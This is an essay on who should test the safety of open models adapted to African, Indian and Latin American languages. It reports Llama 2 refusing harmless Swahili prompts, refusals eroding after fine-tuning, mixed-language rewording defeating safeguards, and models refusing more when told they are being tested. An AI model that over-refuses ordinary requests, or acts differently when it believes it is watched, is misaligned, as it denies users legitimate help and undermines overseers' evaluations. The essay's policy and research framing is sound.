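Most adapted models fall outside the EU's rules for model providers, so their safety depends largely on what upstream developers and adapters choose to do. The release pages for four prominent models from Nigeria, Kenya, India and Latin America don't report how often the models refuse harmful requests. Upstream developers should at least share what only they have, such as base weights, safety data and knowledge of how the model learned to refuse. Adapters are better placed to test the model in the language and setting where people will use it, though a volunteer can't do as much as a government or a well-funded company.

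### What four adapters report

| Model | Parent | Languages | Intended users | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS, Nigeria | Llama 3 8B | English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | Schools, public services and community projects with up to 1,000 active users | Ratings for bias and fairness |
| UlizaLlama, Kenya | Llama 2 7B | Swahili, English | Health, farming, education and other services | None |
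| Sarvam-M, India | Mistral Small 24B | English and ten Indian languages | The general public; about a billion people have one of the ten as a first language | None |
| LatamGPT, Latin America | Llama 3.1 70B | Spanish, Portuguese, English | Researchers and businesses in the region | None |

The only safety results in the table come from Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the model card for a system that the company and the Nigerian government released in September 2025. In Hausa, human raters gave the model 5.00 out of 5 for usefulness but 1.11 for bias and fairness, based on just 140 evaluations. The card lists bias as a known limitation but doesn't explain whether a low score means a lot of bias or very little. Either way, the ratings don't show whether N-ATLaS refuses harmful requests.

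The card also doesn't specify whether Awarri started from the base or the chat version of Llama 3, so Hugging Face's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) compared N-ATLaS with both. Across seven kinds of task, N-ATLaS averaged 44.1 in Hausa, against 28.9 for the chat version, but none of the tasks tests safety. The version number is also uncertain, because the card gives a maximum of 131,072 text positions, which matches the 128k context that Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists for Llama 3.1. Without knowing the exact parent model, nobody can work out which refusals the adaptation removed.

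An adapter may want to lose some of the parent model's refusals. Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* compares the Kenyan health organisation's model with its parent, Llama 2, on three harmless Swahili prompts. Llama 2 answered a question about places to visit in Kenya with a lecture on drug trafficking, treated a request for a story about a rabbit as an ethnic slur, and refused to explain what causes headaches. UlizaLlama answered all three, although its list of places to visit in Kenya included Mount Kilimanjaro, which is in Tanzania. Counting every lost refusal as a loss of safety would hide this improvement.

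Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* reports results for knowledge, programming, mathematics, conversation and Indian languages, but not for safety. The company did check its training data closely for political bias. It found, for instance, an answer about American elections that repeated the Chinese government's policy of non-interference. It flagged about 0.5% of the examples for bias and regenerated their answers.

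According to OpenRouter's *Sarvam-M*, Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M from a base model, which would have had few refusals to lose. Yet Sarvam-M refused harmful prompts in Indian languages when Garg and colleagues tested it. It probably learned this from other models, such as DeepSeek R1, whose answers Sarvam AI considered for its training data. Adapters can therefore add refusals to a model without planning to, and may not know how far those refusals extend.

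LatamGPT appeared on 29 May 2026, according to Featherless AI's *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). Its developers trained it on about 297 billion tokens of regional text, roughly 1,500 times as much as was used for the Igbo version of Olmo 3. In the blog post *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov found that it did better than its parent model on local knowledge but worse on all but one of the general tests listed. The model card has no comparable results for refusal, but the developers promise a technical report.

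Three of the four adapters leave safety testing to whoever uses the model next. Jacaranda Health asks developers to test UlizaLlama before they deploy it, the LatamGPT team makes integrators responsible for filters and evaluations, and Awarri releases N-ATLaS "as-is". Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) similarly advises companies to choose safety measures according to where they deploy their products. A clinic that deploys one of these models may therefore have to do all the safety work itself, even if nobody on its staff knows how.

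### The case for upstream duties

Upstream developers can foresee that others will adapt their models to new languages. Meta's description of Llama 3.1, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B Instruct*, puts use in unsupported languages out of scope. But it also says that the model was trained on more languages than the supported ones, and that developers can adapt the base version to various tasks.

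Upstream developers also gain when others adapt their models. Google DeepMind promotes Gemma 3 with a case study, *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*, about a system for all 22 of India's officially recognised languages. LatamGPT's full name begins with "Llama-3.1" and its model card includes the words "Built with Llama", so Meta gets publicity from a model that more than 75 institutions helped to create.

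Large developers can also spread the cost of safety work. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a project at NVIDIA, attributes slow progress on safety outside English to the high cost of culturally appropriate labelled data. A large developer can pay for that data once and share it, so that small adapters don't each have to pay for their own.

One duty is to test refusals in many languages before release. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful requests in English, but to 13.7% of the translated versions across 60 languages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was higher in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both English and translation while refusing only 3.5% of harmless requests. Low rates therefore seem achievable, although this test also counts confused replies as safe.

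Developers could go further by training copies of the chat model on Hausa, Nepali and Burmese text before release and publishing the refusal rates before and after training. Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly needed a single graphics processor for each adaptation of this kind, a trivial amount of computing for a company that trains models from scratch. The results wouldn't predict every later adaptation, because the effects vary by language and training method, but they would show whether a model's refusals are unusually fragile.

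The other duties mostly involve sharing. Publishing the base model lets adapters use the chat vector, which worked well in Basque. Safety data are useful to adapters only if the licence allows reuse and the harmful requests come with similar harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues' collection meets the second condition, and it came from a university with far less money than Meta or Google. Its training data contain no variants of the test prompts, so adapters can train on one part and test on the other.

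Funders of adapted models could reserve part of each grant for local safety testing by native speakers. Google's charitable arm and Amazon's cloud division, for example, helped to fund UlizaLlama.

Upstream developers have a duty to warn people even if they don't control what happens to published weights. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar position in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code calls for them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users about the risks.

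Cost is a more serious objection. If releasing weights brought a long list of expensive duties, some developers would stop releasing them, and people whom commercial services already neglect would lose the most. Zamir and colleagues point out that fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, so a model without Chichewa is of little use to most of them. But the duties differ greatly in cost. Adding a paragraph about erosion to a model card takes almost no effort, and releasing existing base weights costs little, though it carries some risk of misuse. Testing by native speakers in dozens of languages is expensive, and it would be unreasonable to expect it from a small non-profit developer.

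### Who decides what counts as harm

A third objection is that companies in California or Hangzhou shouldn't decide what is harmful in Hausa or Tamil. Researchers in the Global South have made a related point for some time. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, call multilingual safety "not merely a technical challenge but a fairness and participation issue". They want to "empower local communities to define and mitigate harm", mainly by having people label and compare answers in their own cultural setting.

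Their argument draws on an earlier study that the three wrote with others, covering 11 cultures and subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity tests still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Fine-tuning on the annotators' preferences substantially reduced such answers and often improved the models' ability to answer questions. This suggests that developers can use community judgements to improve a model as well as to identify its faults.

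African researchers make similar demands. Lemofouet and colleagues call for "participatory frameworks that actively involve African language communities in defining AI safety standards". Oppong and colleagues want safety training to cover "culturally grounded expressions of harm".

Automation makes it tempting to skip this step. To localise their prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 write a "cultural card" for each language, listing relevant groups, events and institutions, and had Gemini check it. They refined the instructions on a few languages they knew, then generated the rest automatically. Native or fluent speakers rated the finished prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but they reviewed only 11 of the 60 languages, so the idea of local harm in the other 49 came largely from Google's models.

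A local adapter can have the same problem. Sarvam AI wrote its own instructions for flagging political bias in training answers for Indian users, but it used an American model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to apply them.

It's also unclear who speaks for a community. Nigeria's communications ministry oversees N-ATLaS, and the government can revoke anyone's right to use it. A ministry might consider criticism of itself harmful when many Hausa speakers would not. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia among LatamGPT's sources. Courts and education ministries may see a land dispute differently from the Indigenous people involved. The model also isn't optimised for any Indigenous language.

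An upstream developer could pay for safety data and publish them without deciding what goes into them. Several local groups could choose the subjects and label the answers. If the groups disagreed, the dataset could keep each group's label instead of choosing one. Some of the necessary networks already exist. Awarri gathered data from contributors in all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones, and the same people could judge the model's answers.

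Communities can define only some of what counts as unsafe, though. Speakers should decide whether a joke about an ethnic group is acceptable, but whether a medicine is poisonous doesn't depend on local values. Local knowledge still helps with medical safety, because a nurse in Kano knows which products people use and what they call them.

### The case for adapters' duties

Adapters choose the language, the training text and often the first users. In *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages*, Jacaranda Health presents the addition of Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu as a way to support new and expectant mothers. Meta couldn't have known about this use when it released Llama 2. Adapters also usually have people who can read the model's answers, while an upstream developer may have no one who reads Igbo or Sinhala.

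Adapters' most important duty is to retest the model in both the original and the new language, because refusals can weaken in one but not the other. Where people routinely mix languages, the tests should include mixed sentences. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when reworded in a mixture of languages. Sarvam AI used mixed-language text for a quarter of its translated training prompts, so it clearly expected people to write this way.

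Adapters should test a model with the same system prompt its users will have, without telling it that it is being tested. Garg and colleagues found that telling models about a safety test raised refusal of harmless requests in Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%, and also raised refusal of harmful ones. Even a milder note, that an AI safety team would review the logs, raised refusal of harmful requests by 4.6 percentage points compared with a note about logging for service quality.

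Publishing failures helps other adapters avoid them. Sarvam AI reported that adding Indian-language tokens to Mistral's vocabulary badly damaged the model's knowledge, even after extensive fine-tuning. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), from a Brazilian project, lists in its title both negative results from safety training and a silent failure of the model that judged the answers. Either report could save a small team weeks of work, though neither would help a company's marketing.

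Adapters should also record exactly which model they started from and report problems to its developer. N-ATLaS and UlizaLlama are both built on Llama models and cover Hausa and Yoruba, so a weakness in one may well appear in the other. Reports help only if someone at the upstream developer reads them, so upstream developers should also maintain a working contact address.

Small budgets limit all this. Even to test ordinary abilities, the evaluators of N-ATLaS used a reduced version of an African-language benchmark because the full version needed too much computing. Suitable safety tests may also not exist. The few for African languages include UbuntuGuard, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe as the first based on African safety policies.

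This excuse is weaker for Sarvam AI. The harmful prompts that Garg and colleagues used came from a public Indian collection published in 2024, before Sarvam-M. The company also built its own conversation test of about 3,000 prompts in 11 languages, so it had the means to build a safety test. Smaller Indian teams can now use the IndicSafe prompts from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri.

Adapters can also object that large companies don't meet these standards themselves. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs. All four models in the table are built on Meta or Mistral models. The complaint is fair, and it's a reason to demand more of both companies. But adapters should still meet the standards, because a patient faces the same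 risk whether or not the upstream developer did its own tests.

The duties should therefore grow with an adapter's resources and the number of people affected. A volunteer could try 100 prompts in two languages and state what remains untested. A government or a company with millions of users should pay native speakers to run a proper evaluation. N-ATLaS's licence already requires a separate agreement for any organisation with more than 1,000 active users, and Awarri could ask for safety results before signing one.

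### An invented case: a clinic in Kano

In a hypothetical case, a small company in Kano adapts an open chat model to Hausa for a clinic. The upstream developer knows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, but doesn't mention this on the model card. The company tests only whether the chatbot's Hausa is fluent. A mother asks the chatbot whether a product from the market will help her baby's cough. The original model would have warned her in English that the product was poisonous, but would have produced gibberish in Hausa. The adapted model tells her in fluent Hausa that the product is safe.

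Something close to this has happened. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a real model that presented toxic local products as safe in Hausa. A refusal test wouldn't have caught the error, because the mother's question is innocent and deserves an answer.

The upstream developer could have known about the general risk, but not about this product or this clinic. The company could have found the problem by having a Hausa-speaking nurse check the answers to common questions. The clinic knew best what its patients ask and could have supplied those questions.

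Even a careful check might have missed it. If a share p of answers is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a nurse checks 100 answers and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% could still be dangerous. At 1,000 questions a month, that would be up to about 30 dangerous answers. The clinic needs to keep checking after launch, or to limit the chatbot to appointments and general information until a nurse can approve advice on medicines. *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes a system with an automated auditor, which could reduce the work of checking if it understands Hausa.

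The clinic can stop the harm fastest because it can switch the chatbot off. The company then has to find the cause. If the adapted model still gives the warning in English, the knowledge has survived and the company needs to get the model to use it in Hausa. If the English warning is gone too, training probably damaged the knowledge, and the original weights may help restore it.

The upstream developer can correct its next release, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Even in the new release, a correction made in English may not help Hausa speakers. Banerjee and colleagues report that factual edits made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada, and warn that such fixes may amount to "English-only upgrades".

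On these facts, the company bears most of the responsibility, because it knew the language and the patients but tested only fluency. The upstream developer shares some of it for not disclosing a known risk, and so does the clinic for letting an unchecked chatbot advise on medicines. The upstream developer would bear much more of the blame if it had measured a serious loss of safety after trial adaptations and concealed it. If the adapter had been a volunteer who labelled the model as untested and unsuitable for medical use, the clinic would bear most of the blame.
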